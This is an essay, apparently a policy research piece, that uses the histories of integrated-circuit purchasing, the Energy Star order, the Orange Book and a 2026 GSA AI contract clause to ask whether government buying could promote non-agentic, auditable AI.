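The figures below are from the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, as Slomovic reproduces them. Tilton estimated the government share for 1962 to 1964. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the column for other buyers is the difference between the other two.

| Year | All US shipments | Federal government | Other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
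| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year, and the government's share fell only because other buyers' purchases rose faster. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reproduces a different breakdown, in which the government's share was 55% in 1965, when computer makers had 35%, and 10% in 1978. The two breakdowns may treat chips in military computers differently.

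Prices fell steeply but varied a lot between makers. Fairchild, one of the first producers, cut its price to MIT from $120 to $10 between December 1961 and October 1962, according to RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing*. Yet in March 1963 Westinghouse was still charging MIT $77.60 for a gate. Electronics World (1965) projected that the average price of an integrated circuit would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. A simple Fairchild circuit with two gates already cost 99 cents in 1965.

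The usual explanation is the learning curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall as a producer gains experience. Tilton estimated that each doubling of cumulative output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30%. If *r* is that fraction, and a chip cost *c*₀ when the producer had made *Q*₀ of them, then after *Q* chips the cost is:

$$c(Q) = c_0\,(1-r)^{\log_2(Q/Q_0)}$$

One reason is yield, the proportion of chips that work. Makers produce many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. If the yield rises from 10% to 40%, each working chip costs a quarter as much.

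The formula also explains why an early buyer has so much influence. Raising total output from 1,000 to 200,000 chips takes between seven and eight doublings, which would cut the unit cost by 82 to 93%. If the industry had already made 10 million chips, another 200,000 would cut it by about 1% at most.

Volume can't explain the whole price decline, though. Fairchild's price fell by more than 90% while MIT was buying circuits only to evaluate them. Fairchild may have been pricing for orders it hoped to win, and better methods from its own research would also have lowered costs. A learning curve fitted to output alone attributes all of these gains to the buyer.

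Lower prices brought in private buyers who wanted much the same product. NASA identifies a 1964 hearing-aid amplifier as the first commercial product to use an integrated circuit, and computer makers soon became the biggest customers. Suppliers sometimes sold military designs directly to civilians, but more often used their military experience to design new commercial circuits.

The government's influence then shrank with its share of sales. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were designing for the much larger commercial market, and the chips in military systems were falling behind commercial ones. To catch up, the Department of Defense started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme in 1980 with a budget of slightly more than $200 million. The programme eventually cost nearly $900 million.

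Intel refused to take part. Slomovic reports that some manufacturers stayed out because they disliked the specialised chips and the possible security restrictions. The department did restrict commercial use of the results, to keep them from the Soviet Union. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives and sees this as a sign of how little influence the government had left.

### Who deserves the credit

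Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money. Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture such circuits commercially, and the Air Force accepts that Fairchild developed its first ones without government support. Air Force Systems Command nevertheless attributes the birth and growth of integrated circuits largely to the Defense Department's "wise policy direction" and to its own management.

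The armed services spent heavily on shrinking electronics, but on approaches other than the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million on small stackable modules, the Navy backed thin films, and the Air Force paid Westinghouse to pursue "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without having parts that corresponded to the circuit's components. A 1977 MIT study quoted by Slomovic found that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

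The armed services had more effect as customers. Texas Instruments knew that the military would pay for smaller and more reliable circuits, and Mowery compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize that led the company to invest its own money. Once Kilby had a working device, the Air Force gave the company $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits. In later orders, the military paid high prices for the first units and made progress payments before delivery. It also required a "second source", another American company able to make an identical part, so suppliers had to share designs and know-how.

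New companies benefited most. In 1959 they received only 22% of federal research contracts with semiconductor firms but made 63% of semiconductor sales, and the military often bought from companies with little history of supplying it. But military support didn't guarantee success. Westinghouse, which also supplied Minuteman, never made a profit on integrated circuits and had stopped producing them by the end of the 1960s, according to Elektronik (1970).

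The purchases probably made chips cheap some years sooner. Computer makers also stood to gain from smaller circuits, so private demand would presumably have come eventually, but nobody knows how much later.

### Which conditions hold for non-agentic AI

A government could easily be the whole market for a general non-agentic AI system, which is the favourable case in the earlier model of a supplier's choices. But integrated circuits were cheap to start making, and a producer could begin with a few hundred units. The federal government bought about $400 million of them between 1962 and 1968, or roughly $4 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent more than twice that $4 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

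Integrated circuits also had no established rival for the jobs the government needed done. Separately wired transistors suited most commercial buyers but were too heavy and unreliable for the missile, so the Air Force's requirements for range and reliability favored integrated circuits. Requirements for accurate fraud scores or drug-risk estimates don't favor non-agentic AI in the same way, because an agent may supply them just as well. To favor non-agentic AI, an agency would have to need something for its own work that agents can't offer, such as evidence that the system pursues no goals.

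That evidence would be much harder to obtain than proof that a gate works. Hall's laboratory could test thousands of identical gates against a clear standard, and it studied the gates that failed to learn which hidden defects to look for. No comparable test exists for a model's goals, and a buyer would have only a few models to study. The buyer could still adopt Hall's rule that required suppliers to use the same manufacturing process for the final product as for the samples that passed. For AI, this would mean fixing the training method and checking that the developer followed it.

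The learning curve applies only partly. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so selling more copies doesn't make the next training run cheaper the way making more gates made the next gate cheaper. Extra customers would help by spreading the cost of training and reporting faults, but the developer must pay for the training run before it has any customers.

Private demand is the most doubtful condition for non-agentic AI. Computer makers wanted the smaller, more reliable circuits that the military had paid to improve, and could use them without giving anything up. Private customers might likewise buy an independent guardrail or a system that states its uncertainty. But to switch to a general system that can't act, they would have to give up the agents they now pay for, so a government that launched such a system might have to remain its main customer for a long time.

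## Energy Star computers and the 1993 federal purchasing order

The federal government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped in 1962, but by the 1990s it accounted for only a few percent of US computer sales. In 1993 it began requiring that the desktop computers it bought be able to enter a low-power sleep mode automatically, and by 1998, 92% of the computers shipped in the country met the same standard. The case is encouraging for a government that is a minor customer of AI developers, although the voluntary Energy Star label and cheaper parts were also pushing manufacturers toward the standard.

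### A label, then an order

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for efficient computers, in June 1992. Manufacturers that signed an agreement could put the logo on any machine that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle, about 70% below normal use. The potential saving was large because an estimated 30–40% of the nation's personal computers ran through nights and weekends (EPA, 1992).

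Laptops already had sleep circuits to save their batteries, but hardly anyone asked for them on a desktop. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi 1992), a paper setting out EPA's reasoning, reports that one manufacturer had considered adding the feature to its mainstream machines until its marketing department advised that it wasn't worth the effort.

EPA based the label on a sleep state, which was simple to define and check. It also considered a cap on total power, but that would have favoured weaker computers and would not have counted the hours when nobody was using them. A limit on energy per user would have depended on habits that makers couldn't control and EPA couldn't easily verify. Johnson and Zoi conceded that a high-power computer with a sleep state would earn the logo while a low-power one without it would not.

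President Clinton added the purchasing requirement on 21 April 1993. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), gave agencies 180 days to ensure that all personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the Energy Star requirements. Makers also had to ship the machines with the sleep feature switched on. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a conference paper on the order, federal computer managers had previously concentrated on performance and their agencies' missions, with little attention to energy.

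An agency could exempt a purchase if qualifying equipment was unavailable or cost significantly more, or if the agency's mission or performance needs required other equipment. These exemptions weakened the order, because agencies could have kept buying ordinary machines if every maker had ignored the label. But eight makers with 35% of US sales of personal computers and workstations had signed up in 1992, so a company that didn't join risked losing federal orders to them. Because of the cost exemption, the government also wasn't offering to pay much extra for the feature.

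### How the market changed

In *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing* (2000), Harris and Johnson roughly estimated that the federal government accounted for 3–5% of national sales of lighting and office equipment. No firmer figure for 1993 seems to exist. The government was still the world's largest single buyer of office equipment, and it had spent over $4.1 billion on computer hardware and software in the year before the Energy Star label's launch.

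The table gives the share of shipped units that qualified for the label, from the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012). A dash means the product had no Energy Star standard yet.

| Year | Computers | Monitors | Printers | Fax machines | Copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41% | 19% | 80% | – | – |
| 1994 | 50% | 50% | 98% | – | – |
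| 1995 | 73% | 93% | 98% | 14% | 24% |
| 1996 | 79% | 95% | 100% | 57% | 35% |
| 1997 | 86% | 95% | 100% | 74% | 45% |
| 1998 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 91% | 65% |
| 1999 | 47% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 87% |

The Data Book has no figures from before 1993. The starting share for desktop computers was presumably close to zero, because ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) notes that desktops lacked power management when the programme began. The 1993 row may cover only part of that year. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Energy star computers* dates the first qualifying products to June 1993, and EPA (1994) gives similar shares for the twelve months from July 1993, at over 40% of personal computers and 85% of printers.

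These are shares of machines sold. More than 2,000 models, including printers, had qualified by the end of 1994, but the percentage of models that qualified can't be calculated without a count of all those on sale. The drop in 1999 probably reflects a stricter standard, since EPA has revised the requirements several times and now limits computers and monitors to 2 watts in sleep mode. By 2000 the share for computers was back to 86%.

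### Why makers changed all their machines

Manufacturers told EPA that they could make computers substantially more efficient at little cost or even a saving, partly by using laptop processors and memory chips, which could enter a low-power state without losing data. *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, a later study by Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues, estimated that cutting the power a device draws when switched off typically cost a dollar or less, and found no systematic difference in retail prices.

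Suppose a maker sells 500,000 computers a year at $2,000 each, and federal agencies buy 5% of them. (All figures here except the 5% are invented.) If it refuses to add a sleep state, it puts $50 million of annual sales at risk. At $1 per machine, adding one costs $500,000 a year for all its computers, or $25,000 for the federal ones alone. A separate federal line would save $475,000 a year, but the maker would have to pay for a second set of parts, tests, stock and sales literature. Most makers would probably find it simpler to add the sleep state to every machine.

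In the earlier model of a supplier's choices, the share of private customers lost (*d*) is zero here, because a buyer who didn't care about electricity could ignore the sleep state. Making a separate version would cost little (*F* is small) but save even less. The buyer doesn't have to be large, either. If the maker keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the profit from a customer that accounts for 0.5% of its sales would cover the yearly cost of putting the feature in every machine.

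If the feature cost $50 a machine, however, adding it to every machine would cost $25 million a year, while adding it only to federal machines would cost $1.25 million. The maker would then set up a separate federal line, unless agencies decided that the price difference justified an exemption.

Manufacturers' behaviour fits this account. About a year after the order, E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers* reported that nearly 300 manufacturers had joined the programme and that over 75 were selling qualifying products, "in many cases entire lines of them." According to Harris and colleagues, manufacturers also worried about falling behind with other public and private buyers, whom they expected to follow the federal government's lead.

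### The order, the label and cheaper parts

Harris and colleagues give the order most of the credit. They say manufacturers paid little attention to the label until April 1993 and then joined "almost overnight." Two of them worked for the federal programme that promoted energy-efficient purchasing, and the programme funded their paper, so they had some reason to see purchasing as powerful.

The timing suggests that the order was only part of the cause. The McGovern Foundation's *May 3, 1993* summarises a Computerworld article in which an estimated 70 hardware makers were introducing energy-efficient computers. The article appeared twelve days after the order, too soon for the makers to have designed the computers in response. Some of them may have been anticipating federal demand, since EPA had said in June 1992 that it was helping agencies to buy efficient office equipment. But Johnson and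 Zoi had also written in 1992 that it was only a matter of time before most computers had a sleep state.

Fax machines offer a rough comparison, because the 1993 order didn't mention them. Their qualifying share rose from 14% to 91% in three years, faster than that of computers, though copiers, which the order also left out, took longer. Federal policy already favoured efficient products in general, and companies that had redesigned their printers could presumably reuse the work in fax machines. Still, the rise in fax machines suggests that desktop computers would have gained sleep modes even without the order. The order probably brought the change forward, perhaps by a few years.

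Many computers with power management also had it turned off. A second ENERGY STAR *Product Retrospective*, on power management, estimates that about 95% of office monitors but only 25% of office desktop computers had the feature enabled. The problem was partly technical, and Microsoft fixed many of the faults in later versions of Windows. In 2005, Congress wrote the government's duty to buy efficient products into law. In 2007, fourteen years after Clinton's order, President Bush signed another that required agencies to activate the sleep features, according to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*, a federal guidance page.

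### One watt when switched off

Bush had already used purchasing to reduce standby power, the electricity a device draws while it appears to be off. His order of 31 July 2001, *Energy Efficient Standby Power Devices*, required agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt in standby, or the lowest wattage available, provided that this was cost-effective and didn't harm performance.

Most of the products had no label for standby power, so the Federal Energy Management Program at the Department of Energy had to agree with manufacturers on a definition and a test, and ask them for data. It generally looked for the lowest limit that still left agencies at least three suppliers to choose from. Its public list grew from 80 products made by six companies at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 made by 27 companies a year later.

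Dell responded by committing to design its mainstream desktop computers to use less than one watt in standby. Its vice president for government relations said this would benefit customers worldwide. He had an obvious interest in pleasing the government, but Dell's choice is what the model predicts for such a cheap feature.

Harris and colleagues estimated that after five years the order would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and the whole country almost 4,000. They calculated the national figure by assuming that the order's influence on the rest of the market would rise from 10% to 50% over the five years, so it isn't evidence that the order affected private buyers.

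### Green buildings in California

Better evidence on private buyers comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. They examined whether private developers, who were not bound by the rules, also built more green buildings.

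Simcoe and Toffel's data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener, so they compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others matched on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match, and cities that also set green rules for private buildings.

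Developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more private buildings for LEED each year than developers in the matched cities, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as a 30% increase. The evidence was weaker when they followed the cities over time to see whether registrations sped up after a rule took effect. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant for the adopting cities, though it was significant for 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. Officials in an adopting city might favour green projects when they issue permits, but this would not explain the result for neighbouring cities, where they have no say over permits.

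The paper argues that the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects and contractors had little reason to learn LEED until someone wanted LEED buildings, and developers were reluctant to start one until local professionals knew how. City projects gave the professionals a reason to learn, and the number who passed the LEED exam rose in adopting cities and their neighbours. The effect was no larger in greener cities, although it should have been if the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED.

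The 30% figure is uncertain because the sample has only 26 adopting cities and matching can't remove unmeasured differences. The paper also cautions against extending the result to markets where government buys little, private buyers gain little directly, or the standard is already mature. Government pays for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but its share of AI sales is far smaller.

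### Which conditions on AI would be this cheap

Activity logs are probably the closest match to the sleep state. AI suppliers presumably already record much of what their systems do, for billing and debugging, so giving each customer a readable log of which tools the system used, when, and on what files would mostly take engineering time. Customers who didn't want the log could ignore it. A buyer could check it without knowing anything about the model, by giving the system a task and comparing the log with what happened.

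A common log format could also break a deadlock like the one in construction. Auditors have little reason to learn a format that no client uses, and clients have little reason to ask for one that no auditor can read. Public contracts that required the format could give both a reason to start. Someone would still have to read the logs. The desktops with their sleep modes switched off suggest that a buyer should require a feature to be used as well as included.

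Other parts of auditable AI would be a greater burden on companies. Telling customers that the model behind a service has changed takes almost no effort, but keeping the old model running while they test the new one ties up computing capacity. Sharing development records might reveal training methods that a company wants to keep from its competitors.

A supplier could easily print "80% confident" beside an answer, but making that figure accurate is much harder. Just as EPA chose a simple function, a buyer could choose a simple test: about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. Suppliers might need to do real research to pass it.

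Removing agency would be harder than adding a sleep state, because customers who use agents would lose something they pay for. A switch that turned off an AI system's tools could sit unused in every product, as the sleep state did, and suppliers might readily accept it. But the switch would leave in place any goals the model acquired in training, and a supplier can't offer a differently trained model as a setting that most customers ignore.

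Gradual tightening wouldn't solve this problem. EPA could lower its limit from 30 watts to 2 because each step required more of the same engineering, but requiring ever more detailed logs would produce better-documented agents rather than non-agentic systems. Under a copy of the 1993 order, agencies could also claim an exemption whenever a non-agentic system cost significantly more or did the job less well. Few agencies could have justified an exemption from the sleep-state requirement, but many could justify one for work such as programming, where much of what they are buying is the ability to act.

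## The Orange Book: US purchasing rules for provably secure computers

In 1983, the US Department of Defense set out its security requirements for computers in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. It asked computer makers for evidence that a machine's design would keep secrets from leaking between its users, which is much harder to observe than an Energy Star computer going to sleep. The department wanted companies to build this protection into the products they sold to everyone. The Orange Book is the closest precedent for buying non-agentic AI, because in both cases the buyer cares about what is inside the system as well as what it does.

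### Secrets on a shared computer

Early military computers ran one job after another in a locked vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people work on one machine from separate terminals, and some of them had no clearance to see the others' data. The Military Airlift Command, for instance, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted one computer to handle both. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that an expert panel warned the services in 1970 that no existing technology could do this safely. Steven Lipner himself worked on the problem for the Air Force, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and later managed and cancelled one of the main projects that followed it.

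Another panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, reported in 1972 that teams of experts had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems. It recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every request for data, protects itself from tampering and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The software that implements a reference monitor is called a *security kernel*. If the kernel is sound, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system can't expose secrets.

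Somebody also had to define "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government on technology, reduced it mainly to two rules. If *L* is the level of clearance or classification, a program *s* that reads file *a* and writes to file *b* must satisfy:

$$L(a) \le L(s) \quad \text{and} \quad L(a) \le L(b)$$

The condition on *s* stops a user with Secret clearance from reading Top Secret files. The condition on *b* stops a program from copying Secret data into an unclassified file. The services trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into unclassified paper documents, but a program might contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that copies secrets while the program runs normally.

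The Anderson panel had assumed that the government would specify secure computers and contractors would build them. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, instead promoted a plan for companies to add security to their normal products and for a government centre to grade them. The Defense Department opened the centre in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other countries' codes.

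### From D to A1

The Orange Book's lowest class, D, is for systems with little or no protection. Each higher class adds to the requirements of the one below. The last column totals Lipner's yearly counts of evaluations from 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control of access, records of activity, no leftover data from deleted files | 32 |
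| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory rules like those above | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved software, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The 76 evaluations cover fewer than 76 products, because some makers submitted several versions of the same one.

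For A1, a maker had to write a formal specification, which describes in mathematical notation how the system responds to each request. The maker then had to use an approved theorem-proving program to show that the specification obeyed the security model. Bell and LaPadula had shown that if a system starts in a secure state and no single step can make it insecure, it stays secure however many steps it takes, so nobody has to examine every possible sequence.

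The proof covered only the design. The centre had considered a further class, A2, that would have extended the proof to the program code, but proving code was too slow. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, cite an early project in which highly trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, one specialist would need 33 to 100 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

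Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", arguing that a proof about a design gives no reason to trust the program until someone shows that the program follows the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI disagreed. He thought that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its maker would have released several newer versions. The problem Boyer and Moore described did occur on one early project at the System Development Corporation, where the code drifted so far from the design that the team ended up deriving its formal specification from the code.

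Even a sound proof did not cover every way information could leak. A printing program has to read Top Secret files and also send unclassified ones to an ordinary printer, which breaks the rule against writing to a lower level. Designers had to exempt such programs from the rule and show separately that they were trustworthy. Programs could also signal to each other through shared resources. For example, a Top Secret program could either open an unclassified file or leave it alone. An uncleared program that tried to change the file would fail only while the other had it open, so it would learn one bit per attempt. Developers could slow these *covert channels* but could not remove them all.

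### How evaluation worked

A maker submitted its product and documents to the centre, where a team from government and non-profit research bodies decided whether it met the requirements for the class. Disputes began almost at once. An early draft of the Orange Book had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2. In 1984 the centre gave RACF only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the extra check would slow the computer too much, but a competing product included the check and got C2.

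The wording also caused trouble. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked on computer security together for years and presumably agreed on what terms such as "named objects" meant. The evaluators had to work out the meanings from the text, which no longer included the draft's examples of real systems. Evaluators and makers argued over such questions in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." The evaluators also asked for more design documentation at C2 and B1 than makers had expected. Companies hired people to write it for the evaluators, while their own developers worked without it.

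Earning the highest rating, A1, could take years. Blacker, a set of devices to protect a defence data network, went into development in 1984 and received the rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

The centre had expected makers to start with C2 and move up quickly. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory rules. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, and the centre had turned its attention to C2. In 1987 a federal committee had issued a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92".

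Lipner thinks the policy worked, largely because most makers submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. The deadline was less successful, since 46 of the 76 evaluations across all classes finished after 1992. As with the sleep mode, makers could put C2's features in every copy, and customers could mostly ignore them.

### Digital's secure kernel

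In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers that would meet class A1. A feasibility study was favourable, and a research prototype was running by 1984. To prevent anyone from planting a back door, Digital kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and off the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never finished the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but was still confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Trials with outside users began in late 1989 and went well, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

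Lipner, who made the decision, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better than "living with an unprofitable offering." Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Neither history includes Digital's costs or sales forecast, so it is hard to say who was right, but the product clearly had problems. It was designed for a VAX model that was near the end of its life and was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers were also moving from shared machines to single-user workstations. Digital had plans to address all these problems but didn't expect to recover the cost.

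Honeywell's experience suggests that the market was small. In 1985, its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) became the first system to earn an A1 rating. The original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5% to the market it could reach with a B3 rating. Honeywell gave up formal proof and aimed for B3.

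In the model's terms, these were separate versions whose yearly cost, *F*, exceeded what the government would pay, *G*. By 1990 Digital had already spent most of the development money and could not recover it, so only the remaining cost mattered, and expected sales did not cover it.

### Why the top classes failed

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. A high-grade system took years to build and evaluate, so it reached the market expensive and out of date. Agencies were tempted to buy cheaper, newer systems without the rating. Because the cost of each secure system was then spread over few sales, its price rose further.

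Waivers made this worse. According to one participant, agencies would publish requests for bids that implied strong security requirements and then waive or weaken them. MacKenzie and Pottinger give no count of these waivers, and an agency had good reason to grant one when so few products qualified. The waivers were probably more a result of poor supply than its cause, but makers also learned from them not to rely on the requirement. The Air Force could not waive its requirement for the Minuteman missile, which needed the lighter electronics. An agency without a secure shared computer could still do its secret work on a separate machine, although the Anderson panel had estimated that the lack of secure shared systems was costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

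Slow evaluation probably mattered less than weak demand. Makers of C2 products faced the same centre and many of the same arguments, but still completed 32 evaluations because they were submitting products they already sold. This comparison understates how much evaluation held back A1 systems, since the centre examined them in far more depth. But Digital took eight years to reach full field trials, so a faster evaluation would have removed only part of its delay. Honeywell's 5% estimate was about the value of the rating itself, which no change in the evaluation process would have increased.

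Commercial customers had never asked for the mandatory rules. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and they had no equivalent of military clearances. The rules were awkward even for the armed forces. When the Naval Research Laboratory tested them in a military message system, it found the system almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how manufacturers built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it wanted.

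Export limits shrank the market further. MacKenzie and Pottinger say these limits were part of the reason Digital expected too small a market, and quote the view that State Department controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have interfered with many potential sales, even to close NATO allies. The government did not want adversaries to study the systems or use them against American intelligence gathering, so one part of it was restricting a market that another part was trying to create. Walker complained that the centre also made developers of theorem provers convert their tools to Multics, an older time-sharing system, and then restricted who could see or use them. Looser rules might have rescued a few products, but they would not have made mandatory labels useful to a bank.

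### What survived

C2 features, such as access controls and activity records, are now common in operating systems. Lipner leaves open whether makers would have added them anyway. Some ratings were also narrower than they sounded. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating that applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and many makers had to have their products evaluated twice. In 1999 an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. It largely adopted the European idea that buyers should be able to ask for strong assurance without also asking for elaborate security functions. The Orange Book had tied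 the two together, so a simple device with very strong evidence behind it had no suitable class, and the systems that did try for A1 were so complex that it was hard to prove anything about them.

The newer scheme also had problems. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the American body that had succeeded the centre said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of specific features. This is evidence against the value of the paperwork behind C2 and its successors, but it is weak evidence about A1 because so few A1 systems were ever in use.

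People took the methods elsewhere. After leaving Digital, Lipner led the creation of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the company's process for writing secure software, according to the summary of *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012). MacKenzie and Pottinger saw formal proof moving into systems where a fault could kill, such as aircraft controls. AI safety researchers have also taken an interest. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Schell, the centre's former deputy director, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

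### How close the parallel is

A guardrail acts as a reference monitor for an AI agent. It should check every action the agent proposes, and the agent should not be able to tamper with it. But a reference monitor must also be small enough to analyse completely. Bengio and colleagues think a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, which would make it a large neural network and far too big for such analysis. A kernel could still do part of the job. Ordinary code that limits which files and tools an AI system can reach may be small enough to check with methods from the 1980s, and a buyer of bounded AI could ask for code checked this way.

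Proving that a system has no goals is harder than any proof the Orange Book required. Bell and LaPadula could write their main rules as two inequalities, and critics still found ways for a system to satisfy the model and be insecure. Nobody has an equally precise test for whether a neural network has goals. The 2026 proof about the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that answers questions, resembles an A1 design proof because it describes what training would produce under stated assumptions. Someone would still have to show that a particular trained model meets those assumptions. Boyer and Moore's objection is stronger here than it was for the VAX kernel, since a reviewer could at least read the kernel's code and compare it with the design.

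AI evaluators would also have less time, because a five-year evaluation would outlast several generations of models. They could keep up by testing only narrow functions, as the American scheme now does, but an agent that answers questions well would pass those tests. Any draft test for non-agentic AI has to let evaluators examine the system more deeply, but in less time than Blacker's evaluators took.

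AI may differ most from secure computers in private demand. An agent that deletes files or leaks data is as much a problem for a bank as for an air force, so companies might pay for an independent guardrail in a way they never paid for classification labels. But giving up agents altogether would be a bigger sacrifice than Digital asked of its customers, who would have had an older machine with no network connection but could still have run their programs on it.

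The European approach suggests that a public buyer might begin with evidence about how the developer trained the system. A system that only estimates, say, the probability of a drug side effect needs few functions, so the buyer could concentrate on that evidence. The contract would have to fund the second version as well as the first. Otherwise the agency would eventually have to choose between an outdated system that met its condition and a newer one that didn't. Agencies that faced this choice in the past often waived the condition.

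## The 2026 US contract clause for language models, and government limits on agents

The Orange Book's evaluators argued for years over what its requirements meant, even though they could compare each product with a written design. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Compliance with these principles is still harder to check. The General Services Administration (GSA) had to turn the order into contract terms, and it published two drafts in 2026 before putting a final clause into force on 19 October.

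The clause is probably the first large attempt to set a language model's behaviour by contract. A condition requiring non-agentic AI would face many of the same objections, because a buyer can't easily test a supplier's claim that a model is neutral or has no goals.

### A rule made by memo

A federal agency normally changes its purchasing regulations by publishing a proposal, collecting comments and adopting a final rule. GSA began this way, releasing a first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), asked for comments before GSA decided between formal rulemaking and a quicker instrument called a deviation.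 GSA chose the deviation on 28 September.

A class deviation is permission to depart from the regulations across a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains how it works in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers may use the new wording at once, and must use it from the effective date until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. They may also add it to an existing contract, but only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier must get something in return.

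MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA will use mass modifications to amend contracts in its Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include the clause in a Schedule update on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, will follow.

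The clause took effect a little over seven months after its first draft, without a vote in Congress. The memo that now contains it began in January as a way to shorten GSA's regulations, and GSA could use the same process to remove the clause even faster.

The clause also covers only part of federal AI spending. It applies to GSA's own contracting offices and procurements. The Department of Defense, whose contracts make up nearly all of the potential value, is presumably covered only when it buys through GSA.

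### Three versions of the clause

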